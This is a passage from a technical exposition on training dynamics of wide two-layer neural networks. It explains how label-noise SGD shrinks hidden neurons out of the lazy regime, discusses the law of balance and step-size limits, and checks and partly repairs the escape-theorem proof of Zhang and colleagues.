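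Tu and colleagues tested this by recovering a 5-dimensional signal from a noisy matrix. In the rich case, five singular values crossed the threshold, sped up and fitted the signal before the others could fit the noise. A lazy network learns signal and noise at the same rate, so it never separates them.

The network stays lazy if vm exceeds the largest singular value of the matrix it has to learn, so whether it stays lazy depends on the task. For a d-by-d matrix with a few singular values of order d, staying lazy without the starting outputs blowing up requires a width above about d², or 10,000 neurons when d = 100. Tu and colleagues suggest this could be why lazy training is rare in practice.

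This result does not apply directly to the network of Zhang and colleagues, because that network has only one output and its layers start with different variances. A similar estimate is possible, though, because the input weights can stay nearly fixed until the output weights have grown to match them, which happens when the overall linear map θ = Wᵀa reaches a norm of about m/d. With 10,000 neurons and 100 dimensions, this threshold is 100. But θ starts with norm near 1, and the theorem assumes a target of norm at most m^(−1/4), here 0.1, so fitting the data shrinks θ and moves it further from the threshold.

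A network can also be split neuron by neuron. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, multiply the output of neuron j by its own constant √λ_j, where

λ_j = p/m + (1 − p) q_j

The q_j are fixed shares that add up to 1 and decrease with j. The parameter p is between 0 and 1. When p = 1, every neuron has the usual factor 1/√m. When p is below 1, the first few neurons keep a substantial share of the output no matter how wide the network is.

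Only the input weights are trained. Caron and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with a smooth, non-polynomial activation function fits its data whenever p is positive. This result does not cover the linear network. They bound the displacement of neuron j by √λ_j times a factor common to all neurons. In a network of 10,000 neurons with p = ½ and q_j proportional to 1/j², √λ_j is 0.55 for the first neuron, 0.056 for the tenth and 0.007 for the thousandth. The bound on the first neuron's displacement is therefore almost 80 times the bound on the thousandth's.

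These are upper bounds, and Caron and colleagues have no matching lower bounds on how far the neurons move. They do prove that the network learns features, meaning that its kernel changes even at infinite width, if and only if p is below 1. Experiments in Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2023), an earlier version of *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, are consistent with this result. With 2,000 neurons and 100 simulated examples, the weights and the kernel hardly changed at p = 1 but changed clearly at p = ½ and p = 0. Networks with smaller p also kept their accuracy better when the least important neurons were removed.

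A network can thus learn features while most of its neurons stay close to their starting weights. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is that every neuron escapes, which feature learning does not require. Unequal scaling does not produce such an escape either, because the standard initialization gives all neurons similar scales, so whatever moves one should move the others by similar amounts.

### The largest stable step size

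Most of these results describe training in infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the width also limits how large a step can be. On a single example, as in the toy case, lazy training converges only if

η < 2/K(x, x)

Once the network fits the label, K(x, x) is also the curvature of the loss on that example in the direction of steepest change. It is about m + d with the standard start and the inputs of Zhang and colleagues, whose entries are normally distributed with variance 1. In a network much wider than its input dimension, η must therefore be below roughly 2/m.

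With many examples, a single step can reduce the error on one and increase it on others, so the limit needs a second check. Let e be the difference between the network's linear map θ and the target. In a wide network the output weights do nearly all the learning, and a step without label noise changes e to

e − c (e·x) x, with c = ηm/d

Averaging over normally distributed inputs, the squared norm of e is multiplied by

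1 − 2c + (d + 2)c²

This factor is below 1 only if c < 2/(d + 2). For d = 100 the condition is ηm < 1.96, almost the same as the limit from a single example. Label noise adds to the error at each step but does not change the factor. Gradient descent on the average loss over a large training set could use steps about d times larger, because averaging over examples spreads the curvature evenly across the d input directions. The limit of 2/m is therefore specific to SGD with one example per step. Steps well above this limit make training diverge or take the network out of the lazy regime through a different mechanism.

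The lazy case of Tu and colleagues' theorem requires a step size well below d²/(vm), a bound that also scales as 1/m at fixed variance. In the convention of Jacot and colleagues, however, the limit on η does not depend on m. Comparing different widths "at the same step size" therefore means different things in the two conventions.

This affects how to read the escape time of Zhang and colleagues. Their theorem gives the number of steps as

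384 √(log m) / (σ² η² √m)

The learning rate η must shrink as the width m grows, because training at a fixed η eventually becomes unstable. With η = 0.0001, this happens at a width of about 20,000. If η shrinks so that ηm stays at 1, the formula for the number of steps becomes 384 m^(3/2) √(log m)/σ², which rises with width. Four times as many neurons then need almost nine times as many steps. The formula falls with width, suggesting that wider networks escape sooner, only when η is held fixed.

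Fitting the data takes far fewer steps than escaping the lazy regime. At ηm = 1 and d = 100, each step without label noise reduces the average squared error by about 1% at any width, so about 470 steps reduce it a hundredfold. For 10,000 neurons and σ = 1, the escape time in the theorem is about 1.2 billion steps.

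## Why noise in SGD shrinks hidden neurons

Fitting the data hardly moves the neurons of a wide linear network, so if they leave the lazy regime, they must do so through a slower process. With label noise, they leave because their input weights gradually shrink. The speed of this shrinking can be calculated from the two update rules.

### An exact identity for one step

One SGD step on an input x with residual r changes the two terms of a neuron's layer imbalance, ||w_i||² and a_i², to

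||w_i||² − 2ηr a_i (w_i·x) + η²r² a_i² ||x||²

a_i² − 2ηr a_i (w_i·x) + η²r² (w_i·x)²

The middle terms are identical, so they cancel in the difference:

change in imbalance = η²r² (a_i² ||x||² − (w_i·x)²)

This is exact for every neuron at every step. Label noise affects it only through r.

We can check the formula on the four-neuron toy network. Its first neuron has input weight 1 and output weight ½, and its second has −1 and ½. With η = 0.1 and r = 1, the first step changes the first neuron's weights to 0.95 and 0.4, and the second's to −1.05 and 0.6. The first input weight shrinks in magnitude and the second grows, but both imbalances fall from 0.75 to 0.7425. The formula gives the same change, 0.01 × (0.25 − 1) = −0.0075.

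A step can raise or lower the imbalance, depending on which layer is larger. With the standard starting weights, 10,000 neurons and 100 input dimensions, a_i²||x||² is typically about 0.01, while (w_i·x)² averages 1. A typical neuron's imbalance therefore rises only when x is almost perpendicular to w_i. This happens in about 8% of steps, and the rise is very small.

The imbalance stays constant in infinitely small steps because each step changes it in proportion to η². Halving the step size doubles the number of steps in the same stretch of training but quarters the change per step, so the total change halves, and in the limit it vanishes. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this conservation law for each neuron in linear and ReLU networks of any depth, with any differentiable loss. It also shows that the layers stay nearly balanced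 in matrix factorisation with finite steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t. The squares of such step sizes have a finite sum, which limits the total drift. A schedule of this kind would also limit how much label noise can shrink a neuron, so the constant step size in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues matters.

The cancellation also holds for ReLU neurons. If w_i·x is positive, a ReLU neuron updates exactly as a linear one does, so the same identity applies. If w_i·x is negative, neither its input weights nor its output weight changes. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove the cancellation for ReLU neurons on any batch of examples. If x and −x are equally likely inputs, a ReLU neuron is active half the time, so its imbalance drifts about half as fast as a linear neuron's.

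The first-order terms cancel because φ(z) = zφ′(z) for both activation functions. This identity fails for tanh, where φ(1) is about 0.76 but φ′(1) is about 0.42. The first-order terms then don't cancel, and the imbalance can change even in infinitely small steps.

### How random kicks add up

The perturbations from label noise average to zero, but they still shrink the input weights because SGD corrects each one afterwards. For example, suppose a single neuron has input weight 1 and output weight 0, and the only training input is 1, with label 0, so the neuron fits it exactly. Let η = 0.1 and σ = 1.

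1. The noise is +1, so r = −1. The output weight rises to 0.1. The input weight stays at 1, because its update is proportional to the output weight, which was 0.
2. The output is now 0.1, which is too high. If no more noise arrives, the next step lowers the output weight to 0.09 and the input weight to 0.999.
3. Further steps bring the output back to 0. The input weight settles at about 0.995.

If the noise is −1 instead, the output weight falls to −0.1 and the output is too low. The next step again lowers the input weight to 0.999. The input weight's update contains the product of the residual and the output weight. Reversing the noise reverses the sign of both, so their product stays the same and the input weight shrinks in either case.

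We can get the same result from the imbalance without following the individual steps. The kick raises the squared output weight from 0 to 0.01, which lowers the imbalance from 1 to 0.99. The imbalance hardly changes as the output weight returns to 0, so the squared input weight must fall by about 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues add up the identity over T steps. The change in a_i at one step has size η|r (w_i·x)|, and the change in w_i has length η|r a_i|·||x||, so the sum is

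||w_i(T)||² = ||w_i(0)||² − A + B + a_i(T)² − a_i(0)²

where A is the sum of the squared changes in the output weight and B is the sum of the squared lengths of the changes in the input weights. An output weight that moves back and forth may end up where it started, but A grows with every move. B grows much more slowly when the output weights are small. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the shrinking to the oscillation of the second layer, which label noise sustains.

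### How fast the neurons shrink

For inputs whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, (w_i·x)² averages ||w_i||² and ||x||² averages d. If the network fits the true labels, r² is σ². The average change in the imbalance per step is then

−η²σ² (||w_i||² − d a_i²)

In a network much wider than its input dimension, d a_i² typically starts small, at about d/m. As long as the output weight stays near its starting size, nearly all of the change is in the input weights, whose squared norm shrinks by a fraction η²σ² per step. The escape proof therefore has to bound the output weights.

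This gives two times. A neuron of norm 1 becomes shorter by 1/√m when its squared norm has fallen by about 2/√m, which takes about

2/(σ²η²√m) steps.

It must then be at least 1/√m from its starting point, because a vector's length cannot change by more than the distance it moves. Shrinking by a constant fraction takes about

1/(σ²η²) steps,

after which the norm has fallen by 39%. Both times are estimates from the average drift, not theorems. The table gives them for σ = 1 and ηm = 1.

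| Width | Step size | Steps to shrink by 1/√m | Steps to lose 39% of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 2 million | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 63 million | 10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 billion | 1 trillion |

For 10,000 neurons, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows 1.2 billion steps for escape, about 580 times the estimate of 2 million. The kernel takes longer to change than the neurons take to escape. Because it is nearly proportional to the squared norms of the input weights, the kernel halves only after about 69 million steps. With m neurons, losing 39% of the norm takes √m/2 times as long as losing a fraction 1/√m of it, which is 50 times as long for 10,000 neurons and 500 times for a million.

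The neurons also keep roughly the same angles to one another as they shrink. The algebra behind the identity works for any pair of linear neurons i and j, and the quantity w_i·w_j − a_i a_j changes in one step by

η²r² (a_i a_j ||x||² − (w_i·x)(w_j·x))

When the output weights are small, the inner products between neurons fall by about the same fraction as the neurons' squared norms. So early training with label noise resembles the test case in which every neuron shrinks without turning.

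The estimates assume that r² averages σ². This is accurate only for step sizes well below the stability limit, because label noise also makes the network's outputs fluctuate around the true labels. For small ηm, these fluctuations add about (ηm/2)σ² to the average of r², or 5% of σ² at ηm = 0.1. At ηm = 1 and d = 100, they add about σ², so the neurons shrink about twice as fast as in the table.

Averaging each step over a batch of B examples with independent noise divides the drift by B, because the kicks partly cancel.

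### Why the drift stalls without label noise

Every change in the imbalance has a factor of r², so the drift stops once the residuals reach zero. Without label noise, this happens long before the neurons have shrunk noticeably. With 10,000 neurons, 100 dimensions and ηm = 1, the average squared residual starts near 1 and falls by about 1% per step, so its sum over training is only about 100. The squared norm of a typical neuron therefore falls by about 100η², or 10⁻⁶. Its length falls by half that, which is 1/20,000 of the 0.01 threshold. Label noise with σ = 1 shrinks the neurons by the same amount within a hundred steps and then keeps shrinking them.

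*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) describes the same effect in a network of two ReLU neurons that learns a linear function. It bounds the drift in each step by the distance between the network and the target solution, so the bound shrinks as training converges. Tsikouras and colleagues study the same task with more neurons. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many exact fits in which the neurons do not line up with the target direction, and plain SGD that starts at any of them never moves.

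The drift stalls only if the network can fit every label. If the labels contain fixed errors that it cannot fit, the residuals stay nonzero and ordinary SGD keeps shrinking the neurons. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that this case applies to large language models, because the amount of available text far exceeds the size of the models.

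Gradient descent on the full training set also changes the imbalance through its finite steps, but by the square of the average gradient, which is zero at any minimum of the loss even if individual residuals are not. Consistent with this, Ziyin and colleagues find that models reach a balanced state much more easily with SGD than with gradient descent.

### The law of balance

An early form of the result appears in Ginsburg (2020), *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, which covers linear networks with a single weight per layer. With two layers whose weights multiply to W and a target of 1, a gradient step of size λ on the loss (W − 1)² multiplies the imbalance by

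1 − 4λ²(W − 1)²

This is the one-step identity for a single input weight, with r replaced by 2(W − 1), from the gradient of this loss. For SGD, Ginsburg adds a noise term to W − 1 and finds that the imbalance shrinks at a rate proportional to the noise variance. The proofs use a step size that adapts to the current weights. Ginsburg also notes that the imbalance can stay large if the loss falls too quickly, and suggests raising the learning rate when the loss gets too small.

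Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a more general result, which they call the law of balance. It applies to any two groups of weights, p and q, for which multiplying p by a positive number and dividing q by the same number leaves the loss on every example unchanged. The input weights and the output weight of a linear or ReLU neuron are such a pair. The theorem approximates SGD by a continuous random process. If T is the step size divided by the batch size, then

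d/dt (||p||² − ||q||²) = −T (pᵀC₁p − qᵀC₂q)

The matrices C₁ and C₂ measure how much the derivative of the loss with respect to the products of weights in p and q varies from example to example. Neither has negative eigenvalues, so noise tends to shrink both groups' contributions to the imbalance. Although the weights fluctuate, the right-hand side has no random term, so the imbalance follows an ordinary differential equation.

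For a linear neuron at interpolation with label noise and the inputs assumed above, C₁ is σ² times the identity and C₂ is dσ². The law then becomes

d/dt (||w_i||² − a_i²) = −Tσ² (||w_i||² − d a_i²)

One unit of time is 1/η steps, so this is the same average drift as before. In discrete time the imbalance does fluctuate, but only slightly. Over 1/η² steps the drift adds up to order 1, while the random deviations from it add up to order η.

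If p and q are single weights, the law simplifies to exponential decay:

d/dt |p² − q²| = −T C₀ |p² − q²|

Here C₀ is the variance of the derivative of the loss with respect to the product pq. The two weights approach equal size as long as C₀ stays above zero. With more inputs, the noise balances, generally without making the norms equal. In the linear network with d inputs, the drift stops when ||w_i||² = d a_i², so with 100 inputs the input weights have ten times the norm of the output weight. Similarly, when Ziyin, Li and Ueda trained a two-layer ReLU network on noisy data, the two terms on the right-hand side of the law became equal, but the norms of the layers became only approximately equal.

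They also prove that the noise acts on every ReLU neuron that is not dead, meaning every neuron that is active with positive probability. The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise independent of the inputs, and that both the noise and the inputs vary in every direction. C₁ and C₂ then have only positive eigenvalues, so each term of the law is zero only if the corresponding weights are zero. A dead neuron has zero gradient on every example, so label noise cannot move it.

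### Why noise added to every weight acts differently

The shrinking depends on the structure of SGD's noise. The same random number, the residual, multiplies the updates of both layers, so the first-order terms cancel. They would not cancel if each step of gradient descent instead added independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every weight. For a neuron with input weights of norm 1 and a small output weight, this noise would change the imbalance by a random amount of about 2s per step and also raise it by (d − 1)s² on average. With one input (d = 1), the average increase is zero, so the imbalance changes randomly with no average trend. With 100 inputs, the noise increases the norm of the neuron's input weights.

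Ziyin, Li and Ueda compared three training methods on a network with one input weight and one output weight. Gradient descent without noise kept the difference between the squared weights constant, while SGD brought it to zero. Under gradient descent with independent Gaussian noise, the difference spread ever more widely, because the loss does not change when one weight grows and the other shrinks in proportion, so nothing pulls the weights back.

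Independent noise would also eventually move the neurons of a wide network more than 1/√m from their starting weights, but it would move them randomly, so crossing this threshold does not by itself show that neurons are shrinking. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls extreme anisotropy a defining feature of SGD noise, meaning that the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and cautions against treating training as simple thermal relaxation.

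### A three-state model of the output weights

To test whether oscillation alone can shrink the neurons, Zhang and colleagues replace the output weights' updates with a random process. Each output weight takes one of three values, −η^(1/4), 0 or η^(1/4). It starts at 0 with probability ½ and at each outer value with probability ¼. From either outer value it returns to 0 at the next step, and from 0 it moves to one of the outer values with equal probability, so the probabilities of the three values stay the same at every step. The input weights follow ordinary gradient descent on the full training set, without label noise.

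Zhang and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.4 that, for this model with width m = 1/√η, the expected average of the squared norms ||w_i||² is at most √η at some step no later than 1/η². With η = 10⁻⁴, the network has 100 neurons, the output weights jump between −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the expected average squared norm falls from about 1 to at most 0.01 at some point within 100 million steps.

The mechanism is the same as in the single-neuron example. The network's linear map θ contains the term a_i w_i, so when gradient descent moves w_i by −η a_i (θ − θ*), where θ* is the target, the movement includes −η a_i² w_i. This term shrinks the neuron whatever the sign of a_i, while the rest of the movement averages to zero. Since a_i² averages √η/2, the squared norm falls by a fraction of about η^(3/2) per step. At η = 10⁻⁴, it should reach 0.01 after about 4.6 million steps, much sooner than the lemma guarantees.

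The published proof contains a mistake, but the lemma still holds. The proof treats the first change in an output weight as independent of its starting value, but a weight that starts at an outer value always returns to 0. Correcting this halves the shrinkage used in the proof, and the contradiction no longer follows. The exponential decay estimated above repairs the proof, because it reaches √η in far fewer than 1/η² steps when η is small.

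The output weights oscillate much more in the model than under label noise SGD. With η = 10⁻⁴ and σ = 1, label noise typically changes an output weight by about 10⁻⁴ per step, a thousandth of the jump in the model. The neurons' squared norms shrink by a fraction of about 10⁻⁸ per step under label noise, compared with 10⁻⁶ in the model. The model network also never learns the target, because its output weights don't depend on the data and the expected value of θ stays at zero. The lemma shows that oscillating output weights are enough to shrink the neurons, but not whether the output weights stay small when label noise SGD trains them.

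## The escape theorem and the bounds behind one training step

Label noise shrinks a neuron's input weights as long as its output weight stays small. The escape theorem of Zhang and colleagues extends this to every neuron in the network at once, so its proof must show that the output weights stay small throughout, which for 10,000 neurons means more than a billion steps. The published proof does not establish this bound, though the bound is probably true and a different argument could prove it.

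### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − O(1/m), all m hidden neurons leave the lazy regime by step

T₁ = 384 √(log m) / (σ²η²√m)

A neuron leaves the lazy regime when its input weights move more than 1/√m from their starting values. The notation O(1/m) means at most a constant times 1/m, so failure becomes less likely as the network widens.

In the published version, Zhang and colleagues list six conditions, in which C is a large constant and θ* is the linear map that fits the true labels.

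| Condition | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A1, width | m is at least a constant times 1/√η | makes the network much wider than its input dimension |
| A2, step size | η ≤ 1/C⁹⁶ | lets the shrinking phase last for many steps |
| A3, data | n ≥ 1/η² | brings averages over the training set close to averages over all inputs |
| A4, target | the norm of θ* is at most m^(−1/4) | keeps the output weights near zero once the network fits |
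| A5, input size | no input is longer than a constant C_data | limits how far one step can move the weights |
| A6, dimension | d is above a fixed constant | makes the length of a typical input close to √d |

The theorem uses all of these except A3, which matters only for other results in the paper.

C must be at least about 2.6 × 10⁷ times d⁴. With 100 input dimensions, A2 therefore requires a step size below 10⁻¹⁴⁸⁰, and A1 then requires a width of around 10⁷⁴⁰, which is far too large to train. Theorems of this kind often have poor constants, and the effect can appear at much smaller widths. But several of the intermediate bounds are also false or vacuous at ordinary widths, including the 10,000 neurons of the running example.

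A1 sets only a lower bound on the width m, and none of the six conditions keeps the step size η below the stability limit of about 2/m. The theorem therefore needs another condition that keeps ηm below a constant.

A4 limits only the target's norm, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a sparsity assumption. For 10,000 neurons the limit is 0.1, so the true labels typically have size 0.1 or less. With σ = 1, the noise is then typically at least ten times as large as the true labels.

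### The starting length of the neurons

The first lemma, B.1, bounds the starting norms of the input weights. It uses concentration of the norm, the fact that a vector of d independent standard normal entries almost always has a norm close to √d. The probability that the norm exceeds √d by more than s is at most exp(−s²/2), whatever the dimension. A neuron's starting input weights are such a vector divided by √d, so their norm is close to 1.

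The proof uses the union bound to cover all the neurons. The probability that at least one neuron fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities.

Lemma B.1 bounds every neuron's initial norm by ¼m^(1/12), with probability 1 − O(1/m). At m = 10,000 this bound is 0.54, which is too small because the norms are near 1. The lemma can hold only when m exceeds 4¹², or about 17 million. The same two tools give a better bound that works at any width. With probability at least 1 − 1/m, no norm exceeds 1 + 2√(log m/d), which is 1.6 for 10,000 neurons and 100 dimensions.

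The proof also needs a lower bound on the norms, because a neuron with a very small norm might not shrink further. Zhang and colleagues later use the bound that each norm is at least m^(−1/8), or 0.32 for 10,000 neurons, without proving it. In 16 or more dimensions, the probability that any neuron starts with a smaller norm is at most of order 1/m, so the missing proof is easy to supply.

### The argument for small output weights

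Lemma B.2 makes two claims about a network that is still lazy. With probability 1 − O(1/m), at every step up to a limit that covers T₁,

- every output weight has size at most m^(−1/4);
- every residual has size O(m^(1/4)).

With 10,000 neurons the first bound is 0.1, compared with a typical starting output weight of 0.01.

The proof is by induction. Both bounds hold at the start, and if they hold up to step t, they also hold at step t + 1.

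1. At the start, an output weight of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations from zero, so all 10,000 weights are almost certainly within the bound. The starting residual is at most of order √(log m).
2. For a later step, Zhang and colleagues calculate the expected next value of a_i and conclude that a_i drifts towards a fixed centre near θ*·w_i(0).
3. They treat the distance between a_i and this centre as a supermartingale and apply Azuma's inequality to show that it stays small.
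4. From the bound on the output weights they derive the bound on the next residual.

A *supermartingale* is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its current value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a sequence can rise by luck. If no step changes it by more than c, the probability that it has risen by more than λ after t steps is at most

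exp(−λ²/(2tc²))

A gambler who wins or loses 1 on each of 10,000 fair coin tosses has at most an e⁻⁸ chance, about 0.03%, of finishing more than 400 ahead.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 all contain errors.

### The missing interactions between neurons

On average over a fresh input and the noise, one training step changes a_i by −η w_i·(θ − θ*). The network's linear map θ is the sum of a_j w_j over all neurons, so the product w_i·θ has two parts:

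w_i·θ = a_i||w_i||² + (the sum of a_j w_j·w_i over all other neurons j)

Zhang and colleagues replace each product w_j·w_i by its average over all random starts. The average is 1 when j = i and 0 otherwise, so the second part vanishes and a_i appears to shrink towards its centre by a fraction η per step. But the starting weights are drawn only once, so by step t they are part of the known history and the proof cannot average over them again.

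The missing part, the sum of the other neurons' terms, is also typically larger than the neuron's own term, by a factor of √(m/d) for m neurons in d dimensions. With 10,000 neurons and 100 dimensions, the neuron's own term is typically about 0.01. The other 9,999 terms have random signs and mostly cancel, but their sum is typically about 0.1.

SGD corrects the error of the whole network. Each output weight moves according to how its neuron's output aligns with that error, not towards a centre of its own.

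The exponents in this step don't match either. A4 allows a target norm of m^(−1/4), but the proof uses the stricter m^(−1/3) to make θ*·w_i(0) small enough. With the correct drift, the mismatch hardly matters. All the neurons contribute to fitting the target, so a target of norm 1 shifts a typical output weight by only √d/m, or 0.001. A4 is therefore much stronger than it needs to be.

### Azuma's inequality gives no useful bound

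Even with the right drift, the distance between a_i and its centre is not a supermartingale. When a_i is at the centre, the distance is 0 and a kick in either direction makes it positive, so its expected next value is above its current one. The error in the proof comes from replacing the expected absolute value of a_i by the absolute value of its expectation, which can be much smaller. Working with the signed distance would avoid the problem.

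A more serious error is in the exponent of Azuma's inequality. The proof sets λ to ½m^(−1/4) and allows each step to be as large as 2η·r_max·C_data·m^(1/12), where r_max is the bound on the residual. Substituting these values gives the exponent

m^(−2/3) / (32 t η² r_max² C_data²)

Zhang and colleagues have m^(1/6) in the numerator, and m^(1/12) a line later, but the correct power of m is negative, so it shrinks as the width grows. At t = T₁, the product tη² is of order √(log m)/√m, and r_max² is of order √m by the lemma's bound. The denominator is then of order √(log m), so the exponent tends to zero. The upper bound on the probability of failure therefore tends to e⁰ = 1, which is trivial.

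Better estimates of the norms and residuals don't help. Suppose every residual has size σ and every neuron has norm 1. Label noise then kicks an output weight by about ησ per step. If nothing pulled it back, after T₁ steps it would typically have wandered

ησ√T₁ ≈ 20 (log m)^(1/4) m^(−1/4)

from its starting value. This is more than m^(−1/4) at every width. For 10,000 neurons it is 3.4, or 34 times the bound. A sequence of fair kicks satisfies all the assumptions of Azuma's inequality, so no version of the argument that uses only the size of the kicks can succeed. The proof needs a force that pulls the output weights back.

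### The residual bound omits the output weights

To bound the next residual, Zhang and colleagues bound how far θ has moved from its start. Each of the m neurons has moved by at most m^(−1/2), and its output weight is at most m^(−1/4), so together they have changed θ by at most m × m^(−1/2) × m^(−1/4) = m^(1/4).

This counts only the movement of the input weights. The output weights also move, and in a wide lazy network their movement accounts for nearly all the learning. If each output weight can lie anywhere between −m^(−1/4) and m^(−1/4), together they can change θ by up to about 2m^(3/4)/√d. With 10,000 neurons and 100 dimensions, this is 200, compared with 10 for the input weights.

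The bound on the residual should therefore be of order m^(3/4) at fixed d, which makes the exponent in Azuma's inequality even smaller. The actual residuals are far smaller than this bound. In stable training they stay within a few multiples of σ after the network has fitted its data, but the induction doesn't prove this.

### What one step does to a neuron

Lemma B.3 takes the small output weights as given. One step changes a neuron's layer imbalance by η²D, where

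D = r²(a_i²||x||² − (w_i·x)²)

According to the lemma, in a lazy network,

- D is at most −(σ/4)² with probability at least ¼;
- D is positive with probability at most ρ/m^(1/8), where ρ = 2√(d/π);
- D is never more than a constant.

So at least a quarter of the steps reduce the imbalance by η²σ²/16 or more, and few steps increase it.

D is positive only when the input is nearly perpendicular to the neuron. If u is the input scaled to length 1, the condition is |w_i·u| < |a_i|. For normally distributed inputs, u is equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability depends only on how a single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is distributed. That coordinate z has a density proportional to

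(1 − z²)^((d−3)/2)

In high dimensions the density has a narrow peak at zero, of height at most √(d/π), because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The probability that z lies between −s and s is therefore at most 2s√(d/π), or ρs. Here s = |a_i|/||w_i||, which is at most m^(−1/8) because |a_i| ≤ m^(−1/4) and ||w_i|| ≥ m^(−1/8), so the probability is at most ρ/m^(1/8).

For 10,000 neurons and 100 dimensions, the bound ρ/m^(1/8) is 3.6, while the true probability for a typical neuron is about 8%. A bound on a probability is uninformative unless it is below 1, which here takes more than about 260 million neurons. At one point the proof also uses the weaker bound m^(−1/8) for the output weights, which is harmless because a weight below m^(−1/4) is also below m^(−1/8).

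The large drop depends on the label noise. The residual is (θ − θ*)·x − ε, and ε is equally likely to be positive or negative, independent of the input. So at least half the time, the noise adds to the existing error and r² is at least σ². The remaining step is to show that (w_i·x)² exceeds a_i²||x||² by at least 1/16 often enough.

Zhang and colleagues use the sphere again here, and their calculation has several slips. It assumes that the neuron's norm is at least 1, which is false for about half the neurons at the start. It also requires the input to be long enough but leaves out the probability that it is. Only this part of the proof needs Condition A6.

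The proof is shorter for normally distributed inputs, because w_i·x is then also normally distributed, with standard deviation ||w_i||. If the neuron has norm 1 and its output weight is negligible, the requirement is |w_i·x| ≥ ¼, which holds with probability 0.80. Multiplying by the one half from the coin toss gives 0.40, which is above the claimed ¼. The claim still holds for a neuron of norm 0.4.

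The output weight must be small, though. If a_i were as large as Lemma B.2 allows, 0.1, then a_i²||x||² would be about 1 in 100 dimensions. That is as large as the average of (w_i·x)², so the neuron would not shrink on average. The coin-toss argument would then guarantee only a 0.15 probability of a large drop. For the bound m^(−1/4) to be strong enough, m must be much larger than d². At smaller widths, the proof needs a tighter bound on the output weights.

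The third claim, that D is at most a constant, follows from both halves of Lemma B.2. Since r² is at most of order √m and a_i² is at most 1/√m, their product stays bounded. This claim would also fail if the residuals were of order m^(3/4).

### Fresh inputs or a fixed training set

Zhang and colleagues set up SGD to draw each input from a training set of n examples, but in the proof they call the algorithm "online" and treat each input as a fresh draw from a normal distribution. They use this assumption for both the expected drift of a_i and the uniform direction on the sphere.

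The theorem is false when there are very few training examples. Suppose there is only one training input x. Every update to the input weights is then a multiple of x, so a neuron can move only along x. In stable training, label noise shrinks the neuron's component in that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. In 100 dimensions this component typically starts at about 0.1, but it starts below 0.01 for about 8% of the neurons. In a network of 10,000 neurons, where the threshold is 0.01, about 800 neurons therefore can't move far enough to leave the lazy regime, however long training lasts. A1, A2 and A4 to A6 do not exclude this case.

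A3 would exclude it, but A3 requires far more data than the one-step lemma needs. At η = 0.0001, it requires 100 million examples. A standard uniform-convergence argument shows that the share of training inputs nearly perpendicular to a weight vector differs from the share on the sphere by order √(d/n), simultaneously for all weight vectors. The bound therefore holds even though the neurons' weights depend on the training data, so a training set many times larger than d is enough.

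Fresh normal inputs also conflict with A5, because their length has no upper bound. Among a billion draws in 100 dimensions, the longest input has a norm of around 14.5, while a typical norm is 10, and the maximum keeps growing slowly as training continues. Drawing the inputs uniformly from a sphere of radius √d would satisfy A5 exactly and keep the uniform directions that the lemma uses.

### A possible repair

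The following argument is a sketch, not a proof. It starts with the part of the drift that Zhang and colleagues leave out, which supplies the force missing from Azuma's inequality.

Suppose first that the input weights stay exactly at their starting values. Each step changes the vector of m output weights by −ηrWx, which is a combination of the d columns of W, so the vector can move in only d directions. Displacements in these directions cause errors in the network's output, and training corrects them by removing a fraction of about ηm/d of any displacement per step, which is 1% when ηm = 1 and d = 100. Nothing would correct a displacement in the other m − d directions, but the steps never produce one.

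The size of the fluctuations follows directly. Each step kicks an output weight by a random amount with variance η²σ², and each kick then decays by the fraction ηm/d per step. Adding up the variances of all the past kicks gives a standard deviation of

σ√(ηd/(2m))

For 10,000 neurons, 100 dimensions, σ = 1 and ηm = 1, this is 0.0007. Without the restoring force, the output weight would wander by about 3.4 over T₁ steps.

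This agrees with a general result. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, study label noise SGD near a point where a network fits all its labels. They split the movement of the weights into a slow, steady path and a random fluctuation around it. The fluctuation is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back to its centre. For batches of one example, its long-run covariance is

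ησ² Π (2 − ηG)⁻¹

where G is the average over the training set of each gradient times its own transpose, and Π keeps only the directions in which G is not zero. When ηG is small, the variance in each of these directions is ησ²/2. In the wide linear network, a single output weight has a share of about d/m in the d directions that can move, which gives the formula above. The same kind of process appears in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023), which analyses one- and two-layer linear networks trained on noisy labels.

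The formula leaves out one source of noise, the random choice of input at each step. Including it at ηm = 1 raises the standard deviation from 0.0007 to about 0.001. If the fluctuations were normally distributed, the largest among 10,000 neurons over 1.2 billion steps would be less than eight standard deviations, or 0.008. Since the largest starting output weight is about 0.04, all the output weights would stay below 0.05, well within the bound of 0.1 in Lemma B.2.

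A proof along these lines could go as follows:

1. Stop the process as soon as any neuron leaves the lazy regime or any output weight exceeds m^(−1/4), so that both bounds hold at every step under study.
2. Show that the restoring force survives while the network is lazy. The singular values of W start near √(m/d), here 10, and movements of at most 1/√m per neuron can change them by at most 1.
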